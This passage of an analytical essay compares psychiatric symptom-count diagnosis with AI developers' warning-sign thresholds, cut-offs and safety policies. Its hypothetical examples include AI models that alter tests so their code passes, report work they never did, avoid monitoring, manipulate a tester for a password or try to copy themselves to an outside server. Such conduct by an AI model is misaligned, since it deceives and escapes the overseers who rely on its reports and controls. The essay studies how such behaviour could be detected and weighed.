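| Condition | People with one of the ten most common combinations | Combinations that each occurred in under 1% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Probable schizophrenia | 91.3% | 41.7% |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 84.9% | 50% |
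| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Depression | 55.4% | 90.5% |

So although there are 636,120 possible ways to have post-traumatic stress disorder, ten of them accounted for seven in ten patients. This is partly because some symptoms are much more common than others. In survey data from *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology*, 95% of people with depression had a sad mood and 85% were fatigued, but only 38% were physically agitated. Symptoms also tend to occur together, perhaps because they have a common cause.

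Spiller concludes in AAU's *Mental Disorder Symptoms May Be Numerous, but Often Present in Predictable Ways* that heterogeneity "is not a relevant issue". That seems too strong for depression. The researchers found 222 symptom combinations in their depression data, where the criteria allow 227, and nearly 45% of patients had a combination outside the ten most common. But the method may exaggerate how varied patients are, because it treats two combinations as different even if they differ by a single symptom. The data also came from questionnaires that patients filled in themselves, not diagnostic interviews.

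If AI warning signs also cluster, most models with three signs might have the same three, and a regulator could learn more from the count than the formula implies. Clustering is plausible for signs of capability, since a model that is better at finding software flaws is usually better at exploiting them too. But Spiller's team had tens of thousands of patients for most of its conditions, while only a few dozen frontier models exist. Many are successive versions of one another, so a common combination might reflect one company's training methods.

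Rare combinations may also be the ones to worry about. Duek warns that specialised clinics may attract patients with unusual combinations, so findings from one group may not apply to another. A developer that trains a model in a new way has a similar problem. If every earlier model with three signs proved manageable, that is reassuring about a new model with the same three signs, but much less so about one with three signs that have not appeared together before.

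### The same count, but not the same severity

Research on alcohol use disorder suggests that two cases with the same number of signs, but different ones, often aren't equally serious. DSM-5 calls the disorder mild if a person meets two or three of the 11 criteria, moderate at four or five, and severe at six or more. Counting this way works only if every criterion is equally serious and each adds the same amount to the severity whichever others are present.

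*Limits of Current Approaches to Diagnosis Severity Based on Criterion Counts* tested those assumptions on 22,177 people who had drunk alcohol in the past year. For every combination of criteria that occurred, the researchers checked how severe the problem looked on several other measures. Severity varied substantially among people with the same count, and some combinations with fewer criteria looked worse than others with more. The researchers called severity grades based on counts "at best imprecise, and potentially misleading", and thought the problem was probably inherent in polythetic diagnosis.

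Miller, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Criteria for Identifying Individuals at High Risk of Progression*, showed that the choice of criteria can also help to predict what happens next. In a sample of 13,110 drinkers, they estimated how severe a person's disorder had to be before that person had an even chance of meeting each criterion. Six criteria stood out as signs of a severe disorder:

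- withdrawal symptoms
- craving
- failing to meet obligations at work, school or home
- giving up important activities
- spending a great deal of time on drinking
- continuing to drink despite a physical or psychological problem that alcohol probably makes worse.

Withdrawal, for example, affected 68.3% of people with a severe disorder but only 4.2% of those with a mild or moderate one. The other five criteria, such as needing more alcohol to get drunk and drinking more than intended, were common in milder cases too.

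The researchers then studied 2,818 younger members of the same families, who were 16 on average when the study began and were interviewed about every two years. Among those with a mild or moderate disorder, people who met at least one of the six serious criteria were about twice as likely to progress to a severe disorder as those who met none, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of criteria. Two young drinkers who each met three criteria could therefore have very different prospects.

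The count was still informative, especially at the extremes. In the larger sample, 9% of people with a mild disorder had sought help for their drinking, compared with 28% of those with a moderate disorder and 79% of those with a severe one. A count of warning signs would probably also separate an AI model with one sign from a model with six, and be least helpful in comparing a model with three signs to one with four.

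Miller's group could identify the serious criteria because it had thousands of cases and years of follow-up. AI developers have neither, so experts would have to judge which signs are serious and decide whether to give them more weight.

Signs can also differ in kind. Allsopp and colleagues compared the criteria in five chapters of DSM-5 and noticed that hallucinations count as a symptom by being present, while a symptom of mania such as being "more talkative than usual" depends on what is usual for that person. An AI list might likewise give one point each to "tried to copy itself to an outside server", which is alarming if it happens once, and "writes twice as much of the company's code as last year", which means little unless we know last year's figure.

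### Does the list define the danger or point to it?

Whether it is a problem that unequal cases can have the same count depends on what the criteria are for. The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler distinguishes two views in *DSM disorders and their criteria* (2017). If the criteria are *constitutive*, they define the disorder, and having depression is nothing more than meeting its criteria. If they are *indexical*, they are fallible signs of something else. For example, an abnormal heart tracing is a sign of a heart attack, but a person can have a heart attack with a normal tracing.

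Kendler argues for the indexical view and blames the constitutive view for a habit of taking the manual too literally. His earlier paper, *The Phenomenology of Major Depression*, gives a good reason to agree. Kendler went through psychiatric textbooks published between 1900 and 1960 and found 18 symptoms and signs of depression. The DSM criteria cover ten of them and leave out the rest, including anxiety. On the constitutive view, a patient's anxiety has nothing to do with whether they are depressed, while on the indexical view it is evidence that the makers of the manual happened not to use, perhaps because nine criteria seemed enough.

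A developer's list of warning signs for AI could likewise either define danger or only give evidence of it. Suppose a model shows two of the six signs on the list, too few to meet the threshold, and then talks a tester into giving it a password, something the list doesn't cover. If the list defines danger, the model is not dangerous and how it got the password is irrelevant. But if the signs are only evidence of danger, getting the password is evidence too, and may be more worrying than either of the listed signs.

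A rule's criterion can define one thing and be only evidence of another. In many countries, driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood is an offence in itself, but it is only evidence that someone drives badly. Some people drive badly well below the limit. Similarly, Anthropic defines crossing its automated-research threshold partly as a doubling in the pace of progress, whereas the company's capability index is only evidence of whether that doubling has happened.

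A k-of-n rule could therefore define when a developer must respond, but meeting it would only be evidence of how dangerous a model is. Two models with three signs each would both require a response, even if one were more dangerous than the other. A developer would make the mistake Kendler describes if it announced that a model with two signs was safe because the model had not met the rule.

### What a loose category is good for

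Fellowes borrows a comparison from the philosopher of science Ronald Giere to answer the critics who would replace such labels with descriptions of individual patients. Newton's laws leave out wind and friction, so they don't describe any actual pendulum, but physicists use them as a recipe for building a more detailed model of a particular one. Fellowes thinks a diagnosis such as autism is also too abstract to describe anyone, but that it helps a clinician build a description of a particular person. He identifies three ways it does this.

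A diagnosis helps the clinician decide what else to check. Poor social skills are a symptom of many conditions, but together with little eye contact and repetitive behaviour they suggest autism. The clinician then has a reason to ask about repetitive thoughts, which only the patient can observe, and to check whether the patient's anxiety is really a dislike of unexpected change. Without the category, the clinician would have no obvious reason to connect these symptoms.

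A diagnosis also helps people prepare for changes in a patient's symptoms, which come and go with the patient's circumstances. A list of current symptoms doesn't show which others might appear next year. Because a polythetic category includes symptoms the patient doesn't have, it gives people an idea of what to watch for.

The third benefit is that a diagnosis helps interpret a symptom. Fellowes notes that someone might socialise badly because they don't understand social rules (which he associates with autism), because they have withdrawn into their own world (schizophrenia), because they hold other people in contempt (personality disorders), or because they panic (social anxiety). Knowing the diagnosis makes one explanation more likely, though it doesn't exclude the others.

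An expert might manage without this help, but Fellowes replies that many people who deal with patients are not experts. He cites a report in which consultant psychiatrists made up only 4.5% of Britain's mental health workforce. He also accepts that a category with only two or three symptoms gives little guidance, and that one that groups the wrong symptoms together can mislead.

All three benefits could apply to AI. If a model deletes its logs and underperforms on tests of hacking, a category such as "concealment" would give assessors a reason to check whether the model also gives false accounts of its reasoning. The category would remind them to check again after the model gets new tools. It would also make an innocent explanation for the deleted logs less likely.

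But the defence assumes that the symptoms on a list tend to occur together. Psychiatrists chose theirs partly by studying large numbers of patients. A committee that lists six worrying things an AI model might do has no such evidence, and those behaviours may be no more likely to occur together than any others. Finding two of them would then be no reason to look for a third. Fellowes's argument also supports using a category to start an investigation much more strongly than it supports using a count to end one.

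### Four steps out of five

The signs on a psychiatric list are usually alternatives, so a patient who has no trouble sleeping can be just as depressed as one who does. But the steps of a cyberattack may all be necessary, in which case a model that can do only four of the five can't carry out the attack on its own.

Google DeepMind's all-of-n rule relies on this, but a human accomplice can defeat it. In an invented example, an attack has five steps, which succeed or fail independently. A model gets credit for a step if it succeeds at least half the time. The accomplice can do only the fifth step, and succeeds at it 90% of the time.

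| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each of steps 1 to 4 | 90% | 60% |
| Success rate on step 5 | 0% | 60% |
| Steps counted | 4 | 5 |
| Chance that the model completes the attack alone | 0% | 8% |
| Chance with the accomplice | 59% | 12% |

A five-of-five rule flags Q but not P. That ranking is right if the concern is a model acting alone. If the concern is criminals using the model, P is about five times as dangerous as Q, despite its lower count. A four-of-five rule flags both models and doesn't distinguish between them.

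It also matters which step is missing. Almost anyone can rent a server, so a model that can do every step except that one is nearly as dangerous as a model that can do them all. Very few people can find an unknown flaw in a well-defended operating system, so a model that can do only that step might add more danger than a model that can do only the other four, which any competent programmer could manage. To judge a partial chain, assessors have to ask who could complete it, which they can't learn from the number of steps.

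The right cut-off therefore depends on how the signs are related. If they are steps that one actor must complete without help, k should equal n. If each sign is a separate route to disaster, such as designing a pathogen or shutting down a power grid, k should be 1. A cut-off in between makes most sense when the signs are imperfect evidence of the same underlying thing, so that any one might be a mistake but several together probably aren't. Psychiatrists mostly hope that their symptoms are this kind of evidence. A list that mixes steps, routes and evidence has no natural cut-off.

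### One fault or several

Signs of misalignment look more like psychiatric symptoms, since a model doesn't need to show all of them to be misaligned. But what these signs have in common is just as uncertain. Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011) argue in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* that mental disorders have many causes and blurred boundaries. They therefore reject the idea that everyone with a disorder shares an essence that produces its symptoms, the way a single faulty gene produces some inherited diseases.

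Another possibility is that symptoms cause one another. Sleeping badly can leave a person too tired to concentrate, and they may then fall behind at work and feel worthless. *The Network Structure of Symptoms of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (Boschloo, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2015) took this approach, using survey data from 34,653 people to map the connections between 120 symptoms of 12 diagnoses. On this view there may be no underlying illness, and treating the insomnia could relieve the other symptoms.

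A coding model might alter tests so its programs pass, claim to have run checks it never ran, and leave errors out of its reports. At least three explanations would fit this behavior.

In one case, all three habits have the same cause. Training rewarded the model for results that looked good, and it learned to produce them by any means. Correcting the training might remove all three habits. When the habits share a cause like this, each additional sign makes the diagnosis more certain.

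One fault can produce several signs through a chain reaction. Suppose a model loses track of long instructions and skips the checks. It then has no results to report, so it invents some and alters the tests to agree with them. Helping it keep track of its instructions might be enough to prevent all three signs. The count depends on how far the chain has progressed, so the same fault could produce one sign in a short task and three in a long one.

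A model can have three faults with unrelated causes. Suppose it alters tests because of how its developer trained it, reports checks that never ran because a broken tool logged them as complete, and omits errors because it was instructed to keep reports brief. Each fault needs a separate fix, and the count of three is little evidence of any deeper problem.

Developers can investigate the causes of a model's habits more easily than psychiatrists can investigate the causes of a patient's symptoms. They can repair a faulty tool in one copy of the model, change the instructions in another, retrain a third, and see which habits disappear in each, whereas a clinician can't try different treatments on copies of a patient. But a rule triggered by any three signs gives developers no reason to run these experiments.

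### Two models with three signs each

Suppose a developer has agreed to treat a model as dangerous if it has any three of the following six signs. The list and both models are invented.

| Sign | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds unknown flaws in well-defended software | Yes | No |
| Turns flaws into working attacks | Yes | No |
| Works for days without help | Yes | No |
| Alters tests so that its own code passes | No | Yes |
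| Reports work that it hasn't done | No | Yes |
| Tries to avoid monitoring | No | Yes |

Both models meet the rule, but they meet none of the same criteria. Model A is skilled and well behaved, so the main danger is that people might misuse it. The developer should protect its weights from theft, check who its customers are and watch for attacks. It could also give security teams early access so they can fix flaws before criminals find them.

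Model B is weak at hacking, but nobody can rely on its work. Screening its customers would help little, because honest customers would still get altered tests and false reports. The developer needs to find out why the model behaves this way, retrain it, and keep it away from important code unless something other than the model checks the results. The same retraining would not reduce the danger from Model A, which already follows its user's instructions, even when the user is a thief.

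Now suppose a new version of Model A keeps its three skills but also tries to avoid monitoring. Its count rises from three to four, just as it would if the model had begun to report work that it hadn't done. But these traits don't simply add up, just as the drinkers' criteria didn't. A model that is skilled at hacking, can work alone for days and tries to avoid monitoring is a far more serious problem than one extra point would indicate, because each of those traits makes the others more dangerous.

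The developer's engineers therefore need to know which signs a model has, while a regulator deciding whether to delay its release may need only a yes or a no. In psychiatry, too, clinicians, researchers and policymakers have different priorities, and Fried (2026) argues that no single classification system can serve all of them best. Allsopp and colleagues observe that doctors rarely prescribe drugs based on a broad diagnosis alone, and choose them according to the patient's particular symptoms.

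## Where should the cut-off fall, and would a scale do better?

A regulator who needs a yes-or-no answer has to decide how many warning signs are enough. Psychiatrists had to make the same decision about depression, and the two who later explained their numbers admitted they had chosen them by feel. Researchers have since looked for a natural boundary near the chosen number and haven't found one. Many of them would rather measure symptoms on scales, and some AI developers now want to measure their models that way. But anyone who uses a scale must still decide what score is high enough to act on.

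### Why depression takes five symptoms

The count goes back to a 1957 paper by the psychiatrist Cassidy and several colleagues. Their patients had to report a change of mood and have any six of ten other symptoms, which included insomnia, constipation, weight loss and slow thinking. According to *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, when another psychiatrist, Dennis Charney, asked Cassidy more than twenty years later why the number was six, Cassidy replied, "It sounded about right."

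The St. Louis group started from Cassidy's list of symptoms. They dropped constipation because most constipated people aren't depressed. They added guilt, which every survey of patients had found, and merged poor appetite with weight loss because they saw these as one symptom. The surviving members remembered reasons like these for each change to the list, but gave none for the new cut-off, which required low mood plus five of eight other symptoms for a "definite" case. A "probable" case needed one symptom fewer, according to a summary by INHN, a network of historians of psychiatric drugs.

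| Criteria | Mood requirement | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Cassidy, 1957 | A reported change of mood | 6 of 10 others |
| Feighner, 1972, "definite" | Low mood | 5 of 8 others |
| Feighner, 1972, "probable" | Low mood | 4 of 8 others |
| DSM-III, 1980 | Low mood or loss of interest | 4 of 8 |
| DSM since 1987 | Low mood or loss of interest, as one of the five | 5 of 9 |
| ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current manual | Low mood or loss of interest, as one of the five | 5 of 10 |

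DSM-III therefore set its cut-off at the St. Louis group's threshold for a "probable" diagnosis, and it also shortened the minimum duration from a month to two weeks. In *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (Psychiatry at the Margins, 2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab quotes Spitzer's explanation for choosing five, which was that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much".

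The World Health Organization added a tenth symptom, hopelessness, to its criteria for depression but left the cut-off at five, which raised the number of qualifying combinations from 227 to 545. *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* describes the cut-off as low. A person could meet it by feeling down, being indecisive, sleeping too much, gaining weight and losing interest in sex.

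The St. Louis psychiatrists took more care with the cut-off for alcoholism. In a 1962 study of criminals, Samuel Guze and colleagues diagnosed it in anyone with symptoms from at least three of five groups. The criminals who met this rule were more likely than the others to have alcoholic relatives, and they reoffended more over the next three years. Eight or nine years later, 74% of them received the same diagnosis again. Guze also had a reason to be strict, since many outpatients who had once been caught driving drunk never got any worse. Answers about how much people drank proved hard to verify, so the researchers reviewed 96 cases without them, found that every diagnosis stood, and dropped the questions. An AI developer that had guessed its cut-off could check it similarly, by recomputing old verdicts with one sign removed or with k changed by one.

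### Looking for a jump

If five symptoms marked a real boundary, people with five should fare much worse than people with four, and that gap should be wider than the gap between three and four or between five and six. To look for such a gap, Kendler and Gardner (1998), in *Boundaries of Major Depression*, interviewed 2,163 women from a Virginia twin registry about their symptoms in the past year, and interviewed most of them twice more over about five years. They could then compare how many symptoms a woman had with whether she later became depressed and whether her twin ever did. Twins share genes and usually a childhood, so an illness that runs in families should affect both more often than chance would predict.

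Both risks rose with the number of symptoms, and neither jumped between four and five. Women with only three or four symptoms were already at significantly higher risk than women who had had no depressive spell, and so were their twins. A straight line fitted the data well, and adding a break did not significantly improve the fit. A woman's own risk climbed faster between six and seven symptoms, but this could have been chance, and her twin's risk showed no similar change.

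The two-week minimum had no more support, since episodes of 5 to 13 days predicted later depression at least as well as episodes of two weeks to two months. Severity came closest to a natural boundary. Women with severe symptoms were much more likely to have another episode, but their twins' risk again rose smoothly with severity. Kendler and Gardner suggested that major depression may be "a diagnostic convention imposed on a continuum". Their sample included only white women, so the results might differ in other groups.

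They acknowledged that a smooth rise doesn't rule out a discrete underlying condition. In an invented example, one AI model in five has a hidden fault. Each of nine signs appears in 60% of faulty models and 40% of sound ones, independently of the other signs. The chance that a model is faulty is then 14% if it has four signs, 27% with five, 46% with six and 65% with seven. Although the fault is either present or absent, the risk climbs gradually because each sign is weak evidence.

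Serpico and Petrolini argue in *Crossing the Threshold* that although symptoms shade into normal experience, their causes may not, and that many philosophers and psychiatrists overlook this. They think health and disorder are stable states that differ in kind, even though it may be hard to tell which state a person is in.

### Two of four signs of sepsis

From the early 1990s, intensive-care doctors used a counting rule to diagnose severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients had to have an infection, a failing organ and at least two of four signs of inflammation: an abnormal temperature, a fast heartbeat, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count.

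*Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome Criteria in Defining Severe Sepsis* (Kaukonen et al., 2015) tested the rule on 14 years of records from 172 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. Of 109,663 patients with an infection and a failing organ, about one in eight had fewer than two signs, so the rule missed them. In the first year of the study, 28% of these patients died, compared with 36% of those who met the rule. Each additional sign, from none to four, raised the odds of death by about 13%, with no jump at the cut-off of two.

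Death is a much clearer outcome than a later episode of depression, so vague measurement can't explain the missing step. In 2016 an international task force abandoned the count. Doctors now grade six organ systems from 0 to 4 and diagnose sepsis when an infection raises the total by at least two points. The new rule still has a cut-off, but it was chosen because patients who reach it have roughly a 10% risk of dying in hospital.

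### Choosing a cut-off for a reason

Psychiatrists seldom choose cut-offs that way. *Strategies for Establishing Clinical-Decision Thresholds in Psychiatry* (Kotelnikova, Clark and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that nearly all mental illness is a matter of degree, but doctors must still decide whether to treat or wait, and insurers whether to pay. Cut-offs are usually chosen with a diagnosis in mind, which doesn't help much with decisions about prevention or about which of two treatments to use. The review describes four other ways to choose, each with some counterpart in AI.

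| Basis for the cut-off | In medicine | For an AI threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The score that best matches existing diagnoses | The score that best matches experts' verdicts on earlier models |
| Unusualness | Distance from the average person | Distance from the average model, or from the usual pace of progress |
| Impairment | Trouble working or living normally | What the model changes in practice, such as how many novices succeed at a dangerous task |
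| Probability of a bad outcome | The chance of dying | The chance of a catastrophe |
| Costs and benefits | The level at which treatment does more good than harm | The level at which a safeguard is worth its cost |

Setting the cut-off to match experts' verdicts would build their disagreements into the rule. Setting it by how unusual a result is works for a blood test because the population hardly changes from year to year. But AI models improve so fast that one far above average today may be below average in a year, though still just as able to help a criminal.

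Impairment translates better to AI. A developer can give some novices a model and others only the internet, set both groups a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one, and put the cut-off at a chosen difference in their success. Such a trial measures an effect on people, which is closer to the harm than a test score is. But the trial is slow, and it doesn't suit dangers that involve no human user.

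Nobody can yet estimate the probability of a catastrophe from past cases, as the sepsis task force could with deaths. Costs and benefits are therefore the most promising basis for a cut-off, because a developer at least knows what its own safeguards cost and needs only a rough probability. The next section works out a cut-off from such costs. A developer that sets its cut-off alone also decides how much risk everyone else will bear. Kotelnikova and colleagues point out that impairment, probability and cost all involve value judgments, so the people affected should have a say.

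### Scales in place of categories

Some researchers would drop most of psychiatry's yes-or-no diagnoses. Their best-known alternative is the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP, which a group of psychologists and psychiatrists published in 2017 and based on data about which symptoms and traits occur together. Narrow scales for particular problems combine into broader ones, such as "distress" and "fear", which belong to a few very broad spectra, such as "internalizing". A patient with low mood, constant worry and panic attacks might receive three diagnoses under the DSM, but under HiTOP would get a single profile, with high scores for distress and fear and perhaps low ones elsewhere.

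Official manuals have moved furthest towards scales in diagnosing personality disorders. DSM-5 contains an alternative model in which clinicians rate how well a person's personality functions from 0 to 4, and then assess 25 traits. But this model still uses a counting rule for borderline personality disorder, which requires at least four of seven listed traits, including at least one of three specified traits. ICD-11 replaced nearly all of its separate personality disorders with a single diagnosis rated mild, moderate or severe, to which clinicians can add the person's main traits.

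In early 2026, the American Psychiatric Association's committee on the future DSM published proposals for a major redesign. As Psychiatry at the Margins summarizes them, clinicians would keep making diagnoses and also rate their severity. If they didn't know enough to be specific, they could record a broad category such as psychosis. Separate parts of the record would cover the patient's circumstances, any biological measures, and problems such as anxiety that occur in many disorders.

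Aftab thinks the committee's idea of a dimension is underdeveloped and borrows three meanings of the word from Hopwood and colleagues. In the loosest sense, a dimension is any total that someone treats as a quantity, such as a count of symptoms. A stricter sense requires the items to vary together in a way that a single underlying factor could explain. The strictest also requires researchers to show that this factor is distinct from related ones.

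A tally of AI warning signs from 0 to 6 is only loosely a dimension, because the skilled Model A and the dishonest Model B in the earlier example would both score 3. Separate scales for hacking and dishonesty would distinguish them.

### What a label throws away

Most psychiatric conditions seem to be matters of degree. *Dimensions over Categories* (Haslam and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 findings from studies that compared real data with two simulated populations, one containing distinct groups and one varying continuously. The continuous simulation was the better match about five times as often as the grouped one. A few conditions remained plausible categories, including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder.

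Scales also measure better than categories. Markon, Chmielewski and Miller (2011) combined 58 studies with nearly 60,000 participants in *The Reliability and Validity of Discrete and Continuous Measures of Psychopathology*. They estimated that using a scale instead of a category raises reliability by 15% and validity by 37%. Validity here means how strongly the measure correlates with other things it should be related to.

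Much of that gain is simple arithmetic. Suppose a score follows a bell curve and harm rises steadily with it. If assessors replace the score with a label for the top share p of cases, the correlation with harm shrinks by the factor

φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where z is the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. A label for the top half keeps 80% of the correlation, one for the top quarter keeps 73%, and one for the top tenth keeps only 58%. Going back from the top-quarter label to the full score would raise the correlation by about 36%, very close to the figure that Markon's group found. Developers reserve their highest thresholds for a few models, so a bare statement that a model is over or under such a threshold discards a lot of information.

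The committee on the future DSM replies, "Clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options." A doctor, for example, either admits a patient to hospital or doesn't. Serpico and Petrolini mention two further objections to scales: researchers disagree about how many dimensions there are, and clinicians need considerable statistical skill to understand how the scores are calculated. A regulator or a judge would have the same difficulty understanding an index of AI capability.

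A scale can also support yes-or-no decisions, with a different cut-off for each one. A developer might begin closer monitoring when a model scores 100 on some index, call in outside reviewers at 120 and stop training at 140. With a single yes-or-no category, the developer would have to take all three steps at once or none. The need to make decisions is therefore a good reason to set cut-offs, but a weak reason to record only whether a model has reached them and leave out its score.

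### Tiers, scores and probabilities for AI

AI developers already use graded tiers, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" and Google DeepMind's tracked levels below its critical ones. The St. Louis group's "probable" depression was an early tier of this kind. Tiers let the response increase in steps, so a mistake at any one cut-off does less harm. Serpico and Petrolini cite the objection of two other philosophers, Keil and Stoecker, that an intermediate category replaces one doubtful cut-off with two. That is true, but two cut-offs can be easier to accept than one if their consequences are modest rather than drastic.

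Anthropic once committed to defining the tests for each safety level by the time it reached the previous one. It dropped this commitment in March 2025 because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model can be advanced in biology but not in hacking, so a single set of levels for all capabilities makes little sense. The policy does suggest adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, which would trigger milder versions of the same safeguards.

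Continuous scores go further. One is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which METR used in Anthropic's version to measure the company's acceleration. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed *perplexity* as a common measure for shared safety standards, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

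perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave the word (strictly, the word fragment) that came next, and N is the number of words. If the model always gave the right word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Better models have lower perplexity.

Developers calculate this score after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in reply and called the measure an excellent research tool. But Kaplan also saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it: it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from trial and error. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a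 pretrained model and uses reinforcement learning to turn one into an expert hacker. Both copies would get the same score because their pretraining is the same.

Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model tends to do, so it can't replace a list of signs of misalignment. Using it would still require a cut-off. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Somebody would have to choose the limits and decide what "well enough" means.

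Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes something closer to a HiTOP profile. It reports three things side by side: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A combined score could hide the difference between a company where AI does half the research under close supervision and one where AI does the same share and nobody checks it.

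The most direct scale would be the probability of a disaster. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power have long used numerical risk limits. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, because they set a maximum level of risk, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

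These numbers are hard to check. Suppose ten companies each run one advanced model for ten years, and each model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that no catastrophe happens in the decade is about 90%. If the true risk were ten times as high, the chance would still be 37%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

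Anthropic mostly describes its risk levels with words such as "low". By Mowshowitz's account, the arguments about misalignment in its August report supported a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. A reader who saw only the final word couldn't tell whether the risk had grown or the company had become less certain. Even a very rough range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100", would show which had happened.

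### Five versions of one threshold

Anthropic's automated-research threshold shows how much trouble a single numerical cut-off can cause. The threshold was a doubling throughout 2024 to 2026, but Anthropic changed the quantity that had to double.

| Version | What would count as crossing |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or two years' growth in effective computing power takes one year |
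| March 2025 | The same two conditions, now as separate thresholds |
| February 2026 | Two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace take one year |
| April 2026 | Overall AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, however productive the researchers are |
| July 2026 | The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had sustained without such help |

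"Effective" computing power counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. The 2024 wording, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces, used average growth from early 2018 to early 2024 as its baseline. Anthropic put that at roughly 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace meant growth of more than 1,000-fold in one year, compared with 81-fold in the 2026 policy's example. The amount of progress that counts as "double" can therefore vary greatly with the baseline.

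The July revision dealt with a case that earlier drafts had left open. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI's help, because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI keeps it at the usual ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. But it is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the slowdown and AI's help might keep cancelling out and the trend might continue. The company added that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

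The decision is defensible, but a company in that position already depends on AI for half its progress. If whatever was slowing it down went away, its progress could accelerate very suddenly, and the company would not have met the condition intended as a warning.

Unlike depression, self-improvement might have a real boundary. In a toy model, each unit of progress that people make enables AI to add r units more, these add r² units, and so on. The total is

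1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, progress is twice what people would achieve alone. At 0.8 it is five times as much, and at 0.9 ten times. At r = 1 the sum has no limit, and the process would sustain itself until something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, slowed it down. The natural cut-off in this model is therefore r = 1. Progress doubles well before that point, so a doubling is a sensible early warning, but an increase to 1.8 or 2.5 times would also have served.

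Even the final wording did not settle whether Anthropic was supposed to judge a single model or the expected course of its research. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The card is dated one day before Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because one is about a particular model and the other about where the company expects its research to go. A psychiatric diagnosis applies to one patient, whereas a company can meet a threshold for AI progress even if none of its models does.

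### An arbitrary line can still be useful

A cut-off can help people make better decisions even if it is arbitrary, in the sense that a slightly different one would have done just as well. For example, the risk of heart disease and stroke rises smoothly with blood pressure, and in 2017 American cardiologists lowered their definition of high blood pressure from 140 to 130. Nobody thinks that a patient at 131 has a disease that a patient at 129 lacks. But doctors use the cut-off to decide when to act, and they can move it when trials show that earlier treatment saves lives.

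Aftab complains that the DSM's thresholds don't clearly optimize anything in this way. By his account, the minimum duration for prolonged grief was set at 12 months, longer than the research supported, reportedly to avoid a public backlash. In Psychiatry at the Margins, he accepts best guesses as a starting point but wants the manual to state what evidence, if any, supports each threshold. AI developers could easily do the same. It would be respectable to explain, for example, that they chose a doubling because it is a round number that comes before the point they fear.

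The five-symptom rule is modestly useful because people who meet it are at higher risk, on average, than people who don't. The harm comes from treating the two groups as different kinds of people and denying help to someone with four severe symptoms.

The opposite danger is that nobody takes an arbitrary line seriously once it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a leading developer's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Mowshowitz thinks the same developer would probably also act on an obvious danger that fell short of the line. Mowshowitz would still like companies to honour their thresholds when they think a case shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will always find reasons not to count it.

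Anthropic's last revision took effect on 8 July 2026, one week before the closing date for evidence in its August report. The company published its reasons, and the change resolved a real ambiguity. But it also ruled out one way of crossing the threshold at a time when METR thinks the company's models may already have crossed it, so an outsider could reasonably wonder about the timing. Applying the new wording only from the following report would have avoided that doubt.

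## How accurate can a count be?

Choosing a cut-off by the consequences of its errors requires knowing how many dangerous models each cut-off would miss and how many safe ones it would flag. Nobody has enough data to work this out for real AI models, but probability theory gives the answer for any set of assumptions and shows which ones matter most.

### Six signs

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a developer has a list of six indicators, each present in 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Within each group the indicators are independent, so a dangerous model that shows one is no more likely than other dangerous models to show any of the others. All these numbers are invented.

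The chance that a model shows at least k of the six signs is

P(at least k) = Σ (6 choose j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁶⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, …, 6

Here "6 choose j" is the number of ways to pick j signs from six, and p is 0.7 for a dangerous model and 0.1 for a safe one. For example, the chance that a dangerous model shows exactly three signs is 20 × 0.7³ × 0.3³, or about 18.5%. The last two columns of the table give each rule's results for 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous.

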